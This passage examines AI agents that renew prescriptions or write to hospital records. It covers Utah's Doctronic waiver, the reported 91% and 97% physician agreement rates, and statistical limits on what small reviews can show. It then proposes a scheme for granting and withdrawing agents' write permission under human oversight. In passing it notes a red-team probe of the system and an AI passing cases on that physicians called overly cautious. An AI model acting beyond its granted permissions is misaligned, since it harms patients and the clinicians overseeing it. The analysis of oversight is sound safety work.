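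Software that shows Dr. Lee a potassium of 3.2, the hospital's dosing scale and a suggested 30 mEq could meet all four conditions. Software that places the order itself probably could not, because no professional reviews its reasoning before it acts. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance to tolerate software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, but a professional must still be able to check the basis for that recommendation.

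Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that some experts think it falls under the FDA's authority. The executives would not say whether they had sought the agency's permission. An FDA spokesperson said in July that the agency had not authorized any AI chatbots, though the agency has indicated that it plans a hands-off approach. Utah can't settle the question, because a state cannot waive federal law.

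Certifying a record system does not authorize anyone to prescribe. A 2024 ONC rule required vendors that supply predictive decision support with a certified record system to tell hospitals how the developer trained and tested the decision support software. ONC later proposed dropping this requirement, so a hospital should confirm what its vendor still has to disclose.

European countries also reserve prescribing for qualified professionals. In the European Union, software that informs treatment decisions usually needs an outside assessment as a medical device. A new EU product liability law explicitly covers software put on the market after December 9, 2026. The United Kingdom limits prescribing to registered professionals and regulates medical software separately.

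### Who is liable for an agent's order

A patient cannot sue an agent, so any claim must be made against people or companies. A physician who signed the order would normally have to show that they acted as a reasonably careful physician would, and pointing to the AI's suggestion is unlikely to be enough. The hospital may be liable for its employees' negligence, or for choosing or supervising the agent badly. The developer might face a product liability claim, but American courts have not settled how that law applies to such software. If nobody signed the order, the hospital and the developer are more likely to be sued, and their contract may determine which of them pays.

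### What Utah waived

Utah created its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office and an industry's regulator can together waive a state rule for one company for a limited time. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic's AI to authorize prescription renewals for Utah residents for 12 months. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. As long as Doctronic keeps to it, the state's Division of Professional Licensing will not treat the renewals as unlicensed practice. Privacy law, federal law and patients' right to sue still apply. Either the office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time.

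Formally, a physician is still the prescriber. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office says that every prescription carries the name and license of a physician who works for the company, and that the licensing standards for these physicians are "untouched". That is hard to reconcile with the agreement. Under its terms, the division will not pursue a physician for unprofessional conduct merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal, as long as the physician has had no direct contact with the patient or another provider. The physician could still face a malpractice claim, but the state has given up its own power to discipline the physician for that act.

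The agreement also exempts the AI from a telehealth rule about keeping medical records and making them available to patients. A renewal might therefore never appear as an order in the chart that the patient's own doctor uses. Doctronic's AI sends renewals to a pharmacy, so it has the same power as an agent that can release signed orders, but it doesn't necessarily read or write to the patient's usual health record.

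### What the AI may renew

The original list had 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. The list excludes controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics, and the state has since removed flecainide (for irregular heartbeats) and butalbital (for headaches). The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug or change a dose.

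Potassium chloride is not on the list, but lisinopril and spironolactone are, and both can raise potassium to dangerous levels in a patient whose kidneys are failing. A renewal goes through these steps:

```
1  patient proves their identity online
2  patient photographs the label or pill bottle
3  software looks for a newer prescription in pharmacy records
4  AI asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies,
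   new illnesses and recent blood tests
5  AI approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician
6  pharmacy receives the prescription, labeled as AI-generated
```

The AI must pass the case to a physician if the pharmacy records show a different dose, other information conflicts, or the case is too complex or falls outside clinical guidelines. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can send a renewal back to one. Patients may get only a limited number of renewals before they must see a clinician, in person or by video.

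These steps should catch many problems, but step 4 depends heavily on what the patient knows. A patient whose kidney function has declined since their last appointment may have no symptoms to report.

### Three phases of physician review

The agreement reduces physicians' involvement in stages.

| Phase | Original number of patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it |
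| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterward |
| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

The state has since lengthened the first phase. Originally, Doctronic could advance after 250 patients in total. According to the office's answers, each group of drugs now advances separately, after 250 filled prescriptions in that group, and the office must still approve the move. The original list sorts the drugs into at least nine classes, so if the groups match those classes, physicians will have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list can advance.

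The agreement lists the rate at which physicians agree with the AI as a benchmark but sets no minimum. Utah's second renewal trial, in which a company called Legion renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, does set a minimum. Physicians must agree with Legion's AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The first threshold allows at most four disagreements.

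### What the 91% and the 97% measure

In May, the state released results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician, sometimes because the patient needed new lab work. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that physicians agreed with the AI 91% of the time, while some accounts give 97%. Both figures are correct and cover only the cases in which the AI recommended renewal.

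The 91% is the share of recommendations that the first physician accepted. In the other 9%, that physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains that the 97% counts a recommendation as appropriate if either physician accepted it. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians.

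Applied to 1,000 requests, the percentages work out roughly as follows.

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, first physician accepted | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, only the second physician accepted | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal, neither accepted | 22 |
| AI passed the case on, physician agreed | 193 |
| AI passed the case on, physician thought it overly cautious | 87 |

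The 91% is the better guide to how the AI would do with one physician checking it. The 97% could only be higher, because the second physician reviewed only the rejected recommendations. Some of the 655 accepted recommendations might also have failed a second review. At 91%, Doctronic would have fallen well short of Legion's pass mark, although its list of drugs is much broader.

State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That suggests some of the 9% reflects ordinary differences of opinion. But the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never learned about a patient's failing kidneys, the physician reading its summary may not have known either, and the two would have agreed. Reviewers may also have trusted the AI too much (automation bias),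 as the American College of Physicians (2026) warned the board in June. The college argued that agreement rates alone do not show that the AI is safe to work independently.

About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the disagreements between the AI and physicians as anything from no risk to "minor-to-moderate" risk. An outside team that tried to make the system misbehave found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

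### What 250 reviews can show

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious error. By the rule of dividing three by the number of cases, the AI's true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3/250, or 1.2%. The rule comes from a short calculation. If the true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of 250 without an error is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 250 times. The highest rate that would still produce such a run 5% of the time is:

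```
(1 − p)^250 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/250) = about 0.012, or 1.2%
```

This is the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. The rule uses three because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. An error rate of 1.2% would mean 1,200 serious errors in 100,000 renewals. The true rate could be far lower, but 250 cases are too few to show that.

The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, doctors caught about a third of the errors in AI-drafted messages. If Utah's reviewers did no better, 250 cases in which they found no serious error would provide only as much evidence as about 83 perfectly reviewed cases.

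| Cases with no serious error found | If reviewers catch every error | If they catch a third |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.7% |

The second row assumes that the trial also completed the original second phase without a serious error.

The calculation also shows why it matters that each group of drugs now advances separately. Under the original rule, perhaps only 10 of the first 250 patients would have taken blood thinners. Ten cases without an error are consistent with an error rate of up to 26%, yet Doctronic could have advanced based on its results with allergy tablets and vitamins. With 250 cases in each group, the limit is 1.2% for every group, but not for every drug, because one common drug could supply most of a group's cases.

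Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the requests that physicians considered safe. This could spare patients unnecessary delays, but the cases reviewed so far would not show how often the new version approves a renewal it should have stopped.

### The licensing board's demand to stop

Eleven of the Utah Medical Licensing Board's 14 members (2026) signed a letter on April 20 recommending that the state suspend the trial immediately. They had learned of the trial only after it went live. They argued that each refill requires a fresh clinical decision, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, later cited blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

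The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) states that several medical professionals had vetted the plan, that a physician was reviewing every refill, and that the trial therefore already met the standard of care. It also reminds the board that its role is advisory. Doctronic said it was "participating in the process as designed", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*.

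The state's answer was reasonable for the first phase. The board's objection mainly concerns later phases, when a patient may have taken the drug before a physician looks at the case. Since then, the board and the office have set up a joint working group that reviews new proposals before the state approves them.

### Should the AI have to see the chart?

Pharmacy records show which drugs a patient has collected, but not laboratory results, diagnoses or a specialist's reasons for stopping a drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers three ways to deal with this gap. The state could allow a renewal only if Doctronic retrieved the patient's existing health record or the patient accepted a free video visit. It could instead require Doctronic to recommend these steps but let patients decline and record why, or it could leave the rules unchanged.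 The office recommended the second option.

Its main argument was that other prescribers often work without the full record too. Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own records, and telehealth companies routinely renew drugs for patients they have never met. A strict requirement would also exclude some of the people who need the service most, since an estimated 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The memorandum also cites an estimate linking skipped medicines to about 125,000 American deaths a year, but the trial has not yet shown that it prevents such deaths.

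The office conceded that the comparison is imperfect. An emergency physician can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them. In addition, past results matter most in long-term illness, which Doctronic's AI handles.

The claim that the drug list already leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring is a weaker part of the argument. The list includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which the memorandum says kidney results are relevant. The memorandum also proposes that patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic, have a recent blood test on file, and that patients on certain blood thinners have current results before each release under a new schedule of physician visits. For those drugs, the office is in effect asking for part of the chart. A simpler rule would require the relevant result for any drug whose safety depends on one, whether from the record or from a new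 test.

The state's slides to the board list "improved EHR and continuity of care requirements" among the changes to the trial, but give no details of those requirements.

### Mello's criticisms

Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health law, published an analysis of the trial in March. According to the summary in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), she credited the safeguards but found little evidence from before the launch and no plan for independent evaluation. She also pointed out that an expiring prescription gets patients in to see a doctor, who may find other problems. She warned of "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to a system after approval without the same scrutiny.

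Doctronic's main evidence before the launch was its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of them, and the treatment plans matched in 99.2%. But diagnosing a new illness is a different task from noticing that an old prescription has become unsafe. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on refills first.

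Mello also questioned who would pay if the AI harmed someone, because Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability. The terms included a clause that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office agreed in its memorandum that this was a problem. It proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. It now says that companies in its program may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must either insure themselves against it or be able to cover it.

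The state has since published results and started an outside evaluation, and its slides list Mello as a member of its advisory group. Her point about accountability still matters for hospitals, which should check a vendor's contract for similar clauses before letting its agent write to health records.

### Have renewals without review begun?

Utah's trial has apparently not moved past its first phase. It was still in that phase seven months after the launch, according to Fierce Healthcare, and neither the state nor Doctronic seems to have announced a move to the second. The original 12 months ended in October 2026. The state can extend the agreement but does not seem to have given public notice of an extension.

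*Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the state added three trials in October that could eventually provide care plans and drugs without human review. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nolla Health, one of the state's newer participants, may use AI to write first prescriptions for acne. The AI may choose only creams and other treatments applied to the skin, and a mistake with an acne cream is easier to correct than one with a blood thinner. In the first stage, two physicians must approve each prescription, and their agreement with the AI must reach 95% before Nolla can apply to move to the next stage.

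Nolla's agreement with Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), preserves claims by people who are "physically harmed", while Doctronic's agreement covers harm of any kind. The office says patients in all its trials keep their usual legal remedies.

Other states have copied Utah's method of waiving rules for AI companies, but none seems to have an AI renewing prescriptions under such a waiver yet. Arizona and Texas have programs that can relax rules for these companies, and Perrone reports that Wyoming is waiving rules too. Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have gone further and introduced bills to license AI medical services permanently. Many of these bills are based on a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favors AI.

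## How should write permission be graded?

In Utah's trial, physicians must review 250 prescriptions for every group of drugs before they reduce their oversight, even though a mistake with a blood thinner is far more dangerous than one with an allergy tablet. The problem is broader in hospitals, where one agent may be able to write notes, order blood tests and prescribe potassium. Any single rule will be too strict for some of these actions and too lax for others.

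Each of the three basic options has a drawback. If the agent can only read, the physician has to turn its answer into an order by hand. That adds work and risks transcription errors, as Ye, Dineen and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025). If the agent drafts the order, a person still decides whether to approve it, but that person will miss some errors. If the agent writes the order alone, nobody waits for a signature, but no physician sees the order before staff act on it.

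### Published levels of autonomy

Most published schemes assign a single level to the whole agent. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. The levels of driving automation are a well-known descendant.

Ye and colleagues define four levels for medical language models. At L0 the model gives general information, at L1 it extracts and summarizes data, and at L2 it makes recommendations about a particular patient. At L3, the highest, it can prepare orders, messages and referrals, but a clinician must review them before they take effect.

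Two American schemes go further, but they place the same behavior at very different levels. The AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, classifies AI for physicians' billing codes. PHTI, which evaluates health technology, held a workshop with health systems, insurers, developers, investors and federal agencies, and its *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026) sets out four levels for prescribing.

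| Scheme | Clinician must approve each action | Action goes ahead unless someone stops it in time | Software acts and people oversee it, if at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | L3, the highest level | No level | Expected later, for pre-approved low-risk steps |
| AMA | Autonomous, Level I | Autonomous, Level II | Autonomous, Level III |
| PHTI | Level 2, "semi-autonomous" | No level | Level 3 with an approved algorithm, Level 4 without oversight |

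A product that the AMA would class as autonomous may therefore be unable to act until a physician agrees. A hospital can't tell from the word "autonomous" what happens to an order if nobody responds to it, so it should ask the vendor.

Professional guidance consistently recommends that a person approve high-risk actions. In *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (2026), Dinc and Ardic would let an agent retrieve laboratory results and follow trends after surgery, but would make it consult a clinician before changing a dose or ordering a scan. In June 2026, the AMA adopted a policy that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. The AMA's billing scheme still has a level for software that starts treatment by itself, but this does not mean the AMA endorses such software.

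The main disagreement is about low-risk writes. Ye and colleagues expect agents to carry out some of these without individual approval. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and developers, is stricter. In its July guide (CHAI, 2026), the coalition calls for an authenticated person to attest to an agent's output before it enters the record, and for the agent's additions and changes to be marked there.

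In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national cybersecurity agencies are stricter still and advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Health data is sensitive, so this advice, taken literally, would rule out even a read-only agent in most hospitals.

No trial has compared these schemes. A single level for the whole agent also ignores what the agent is writing, which matters at least as much as how independently it works. For this reason, *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills for Healthcare* (2026) scores autonomy separately from effect on clinical decisions. Dinc and Ardic likewise set an agent's limits by clinical scope, authority to act and the risk of the decision. A hospital can apply the same idea to each kind of write.

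### Four properties of a write

Four properties determine how much permission a write should get: whether staff can undo its effect, how soon it takes effect, how likely someone is to notice an error, and how bad the harm could be. To rate the potential harm, a hospital could use the World Health Organization's classes, which *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) lists as none, mild, moderate, severe and death.

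The table applies these properties to six writes. The last column is a judgment about the most permission each should get at present, after testing.

| Write | Can staff undo the effect? | Time before it has an effect | Would someone notice an error? | Worst likely harm | Most permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note | Partly, by amending it | When someone relies on it | Sometimes, at signing | Severe | Draft |
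| Routine blood test | Until the blood draw | Hours | Rarely | Mild | Write alone, within limits |
| Referral | Usually | Days or weeks | Often, if the clinic checks it | Moderate | Delayed release |
| Message to a patient | Not once the patient acts on it | Minutes | Only if the patient asks | Severe | Draft |
| Oral potassium | Until the patient swallows it | An hour or more | Often, if the chart shows the problem | Death | Draft, with delayed release for a few simple cases |
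| Intravenous potassium | Partly, by stopping the infusion | Minutes | Often, if the chart shows the problem | Death | Draft |

A hospital should not average the four properties. For example, if a mistaken referral takes weeks to affect a patient, staff have weeks to correct it, but only if someone notices the mistake.

In the United States, an agent has no license to order even a blood test, so "write alone" would have to mean carrying out a standing order that the medical staff approved beforehand, where state rules allow software to carry out such orders. This arrangement would also conflict with CHAI's guide unless that approval counted as the attestation.

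### Expected harm from three writes

A short calculation shows how the properties combine:

```
expected harm = chance of error × chance it is not caught in time × severity
```

Time and reversibility affect the middle term, because staff have longer to catch an error when its effect is slow or reversible. Severity is measured in points, with one point equal to the harm of a needless needle stick. The figures below are illustrative.

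| Write | Chance of error | Chance not caught in time | Severity | Expected harm per 1,000 writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft note that a clinician signs | 30% | 50% | 2 | 300 |
| Routine blood test, agent alone | 5% | 80% | 1 | 40 |
| Intravenous potassium, agent alone | 1% | 30% | 1,000 | 3,000 |

In this example, the agent makes the fewest errors with intravenous potassium, and staff catch most of them, but potassium still causes by far the most expected harm. To reduce that harm to the level of the blood test, the agent could make only one error in 7,500 potassium orders. If a test finds no errors, the highest plausible error rate is about three divided by the number of orders, so the hospital would need about 22,500 orders without an error to show that the agent meets this limit.

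The note does worse than the blood test, even though a clinician signs it, because it contains many statements that could be wrong. The 30% is close to the share of notes with an error in the census of AI scribes. The severity of 2 may be too low, since Fox and colleagues graded 476 of 617 findings in that census as critical, meaning they could plausibly affect care or safety. But they had already selected for errors that seemed important, so that share does not describe scribe errors in general.

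Real inputs would be uncertain too. In the Charité test of write checks, 19.4% of runs without the added checks had a serious error, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 12.7% to 26.2%. Eminovic and colleagues also found lower shares under other definitions of "serious". The ranking of the three writes is less sensitive to this uncertainty than the totals are. If intravenous potassium had a severity of 100, its expected harm would equal the note's and still be well above the blood test's.

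The same calculation shows which orders benefit most from a clinician's signature. Suppose a clinician reviews each order for a minute and catches 60% of the errors, and later checks work as well as before. Reviewing 1,000 orders takes about 17 hours and removes 24 points of harm if the orders are for blood tests, compared with 1,800 if they are for intravenous potassium.

### Cancellations, allergies and small writes

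Cancelling an order can harm a patient even though a physician can place it again in seconds, because the patient may miss doses before anyone notices. A hospital should therefore grade a cancellation by the harm of going without the treatment. The agent could freely delete its own unsigned drafts, but if a person placed the order, the agent should only propose cancelling it. The cybersecurity agencies similarly advise that a person approve actions where an error would have serious consequences, including "deletion of critical records", as quoted in Cybersecurity Dive.

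An allergy entry is harder to grade. It does well on two of the four properties because it is easy to change and may have no effect for years. It does badly on the other two because later staff rely on it and a wrong entry can be fatal. In their rules for grading errors in notes, Fox and colleagues address this by classing an error as critical if it removes a safety net, such as an allergy warning, even if nobody would treat the patient differently today.

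The agent should therefore only propose changes to the allergy list, showing the sentence it relied on, and a clinician or pharmacist should confirm them with the patient. This adds little work because allergies change much less often than drug orders. Removing an allergy should take more evidence than adding one, since wrongly removing one is more dangerous.

A hospital can approve each kind of small write separately and never look at the total. In the example, 75,000 blood tests carry the same expected harm as 1,000 orders for intravenous potassium. The true harm may be greater, since repeated blood draws can make a hospital patient anemic. One person interviewed for *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) warned that unreviewed AI entries about patients' histories would lead to "terrible mistakes" once there were enough of them. A hospital should limit an agent's writes per patient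 and in total, and have someone regularly review a random sample.

### How to widen permission

A hospital can start with silent running, in which the agent processes real cases and records what it would have ordered, but nobody sees or acts on its proposals. CHAI (2024) places this step before a small pilot. Reviewers can then compare the agent's potassium orders with the physicians'. They should judge the disagreements without knowing who wrote which order, because the physician may have been wrong. They also need to check some agreements, since the agent and the physician could both have missed failing kidneys. Silent running can't show how staff would respond to the agent's orders, so the hospital still needs a pilot.

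The next step is a narrow list of allowed actions. CHAI's *Agentic AI* notes that a workflow is easier to monitor when designers can fully specify it in advance. Some of these workflows may not need an agent. If the potassium task only requires applying a fixed scale to two laboratory results, ordinary software can do it more predictably.

An agent can also act only on the cases it handles best. Ye and colleagues prefer a system that acts on 20% of tasks with 99% accuracy to one that acts on 80% with 80% accuracy. Out of 1,000 tasks, the first makes two errors and leaves 800 tasks to people, while the second makes 160 errors and leaves 200. The first is safer if people have time to do the 800 tasks it leaves.

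Dose and rate limits then contain the errors that remain. An invented permission for the potassium agent might combine several of these measures:

```
may order:      oral potassium chloride, 10 or 20 mEq, once
only if:        potassium 3.0 to 3.4 and normal kidney function,
                both measured within 12 hours
limits:         1 order per patient per day, 20 orders per day in total
release:        60 minutes after a clinician gets the alert,
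                unless someone cancels
otherwise:      leave a draft
```

Software outside the model should enforce all of this. The daily total limits how many patients a fault can affect. If staff take three days to notice that the agent has misread the scale, at most 60 patients will have received a wrong order.

The release line uses delayed release, which resembles the AMA's Level II. The AMA requires a "reasonable opportunity" to stop the action, for example through an alert. But if the physician is in surgery for that hour, the order goes ahead without review, and the log may look as though someone accepted it. The hospital should record whether anyone opened the order, and hold it as a draft if nobody did. Delayed release suits a referral better than an urgent drug, because delaying the drug could cause harm.

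### When to take permission away

Permission should also shrink automatically when errors appear. PHTI describes safety limits that tighten if harmful events increase. Deciding how many errors should trigger the change is difficult. Suppose the hospital accepts one minor error per 1,000 writes. The table shows how likely two rules are to withdraw permission within 1,000 writes, if errors are independent and staff find all of them.

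| Withdraw permission after | Acceptable agent (1 error per 1,000) | Bad agent (5 errors per 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 error | 63% | 99% |
| 3 errors | 8% | 88% |

For minor errors, it is better to withdraw write permission after three than after one, because an agent that has made only one is usually acceptable. A single error that could kill someone should be enough to withdraw it.

CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* offers measures that could serve as triggers, such as how often an agent breaks a rule, but sets no universal threshold for most of them. It also distinguishes handovers that policy requires or that reflect real uncertainty from those where a person has to rescue the agent from a task it should have managed. Only the rescues count as failures. Without this distinction, a hospital could penalize an agent for being careful.

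When the agent loses permission, it should go back to drafting, and a named person should take over its unfinished work. Otherwise patients who depended on its orders could go without treatment. The record system must also check permission at every write. If it checked only at startup, an agent that had just lost permission could keep writing. The cybersecurity agencies warn that attackers can also exploit outdated approvals in such systems.

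A new model version should normally return to silent running. PHTI's workshop discussed a looser approach that would let a company validate its method for adjusting doses once and then update the underlying model without a full resubmission. That is reasonable if fixed rules calculate the dose and have not changed, but riskier if the language model chooses the dose or gathers the facts used to set it.

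A hospital can't grade write permission for agents it doesn't know about. CHAI reports that one health system found about three times as many agents built with its approved low-code tools as uses that had passed formal review. The record should therefore block writes from any agent without an approved permission.

### The case for letting agents write more

Waiting for a person also harms patients. PHTI reports that nearly half of American adults have high blood pressure and that only one in four of them has it under control, although effective drugs are usually cheap. The workshop participants argued that hospitals should compare an agent with the care patients actually get, not with ideal care. In the Stanford insulin trial, patients in usual care waited weeks longer for the right dose. In the Philadelphia trial, a near-hard stop delayed drugs that patients needed. Reviewers also get tired,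 and PHTI calls human review of every autonomous action unworkable at scale.

The expected-harm example can include delay. Requiring signatures on 1,000 blood tests removes 24 points of harm. If a late signature makes a test miss the morning round, the patient needs a separate needle stick, which adds one point of harm. Requiring signatures therefore does more harm than good if it makes more than 24 of the 1,000 tests miss the round. For intravenous potassium, delay would have to add more than 1,800 points of harm to outweigh the benefit.

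This argument is convincing for frequent, low-risk tasks where someone has measured the delay. It is less convincing for dangerous drugs in a hospital, where a physician is usually available and patients would seldom go without care otherwise. PHTI's evidence is also weaker for higher levels of autonomy. Randomized trials support tools that advise clinicians on blood pressure, but PHTI calls full autonomy hypothetical and cites only pilots for the level below it.

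### The case for keeping agents read-only

An agent's errors can be rare, correlated and copied at scale. Suppose an agent places 100 orders a day and gets 1% of them wrong on average. If the errors are independent, there is about one a day, and silent running will soon reveal them. But the agent might instead be perfect on most days and get every order wrong on one day in 100, perhaps when a laboratory changes its units. The average is the same, yet there is a 60% chance that 50 days of silent running will include no bad day:

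```
0.99 ^ 50 = 0.605
```

The hospital would then have 5,000 orders without an error. Dividing three by 5,000 would put the error rate below 0.06%, when the true long-run rate is 1%. The calculation fails because orders from the same day are not independent, so the hospital has effectively tested only 50 cases.

Correlated errors are a strong argument against giving an agent broad permission based on a good test score. They are also a reason for daily limits, which would cap a bad day at 20 orders instead of 100. They are a weaker argument against drafts, which a reviewer can still stop. Read-only access doesn't prevent them. If the agent misreads the new units, it will give every physician who asks the same wrong potassium result, and some will order treatment based on it.

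A hospital should still keep an agent read-only if it can't trace the agent's writes, limit their number or stop them within minutes. Without those controls, the hospital could neither limit the damage from an agent's errors nor find all the affected patients afterward.
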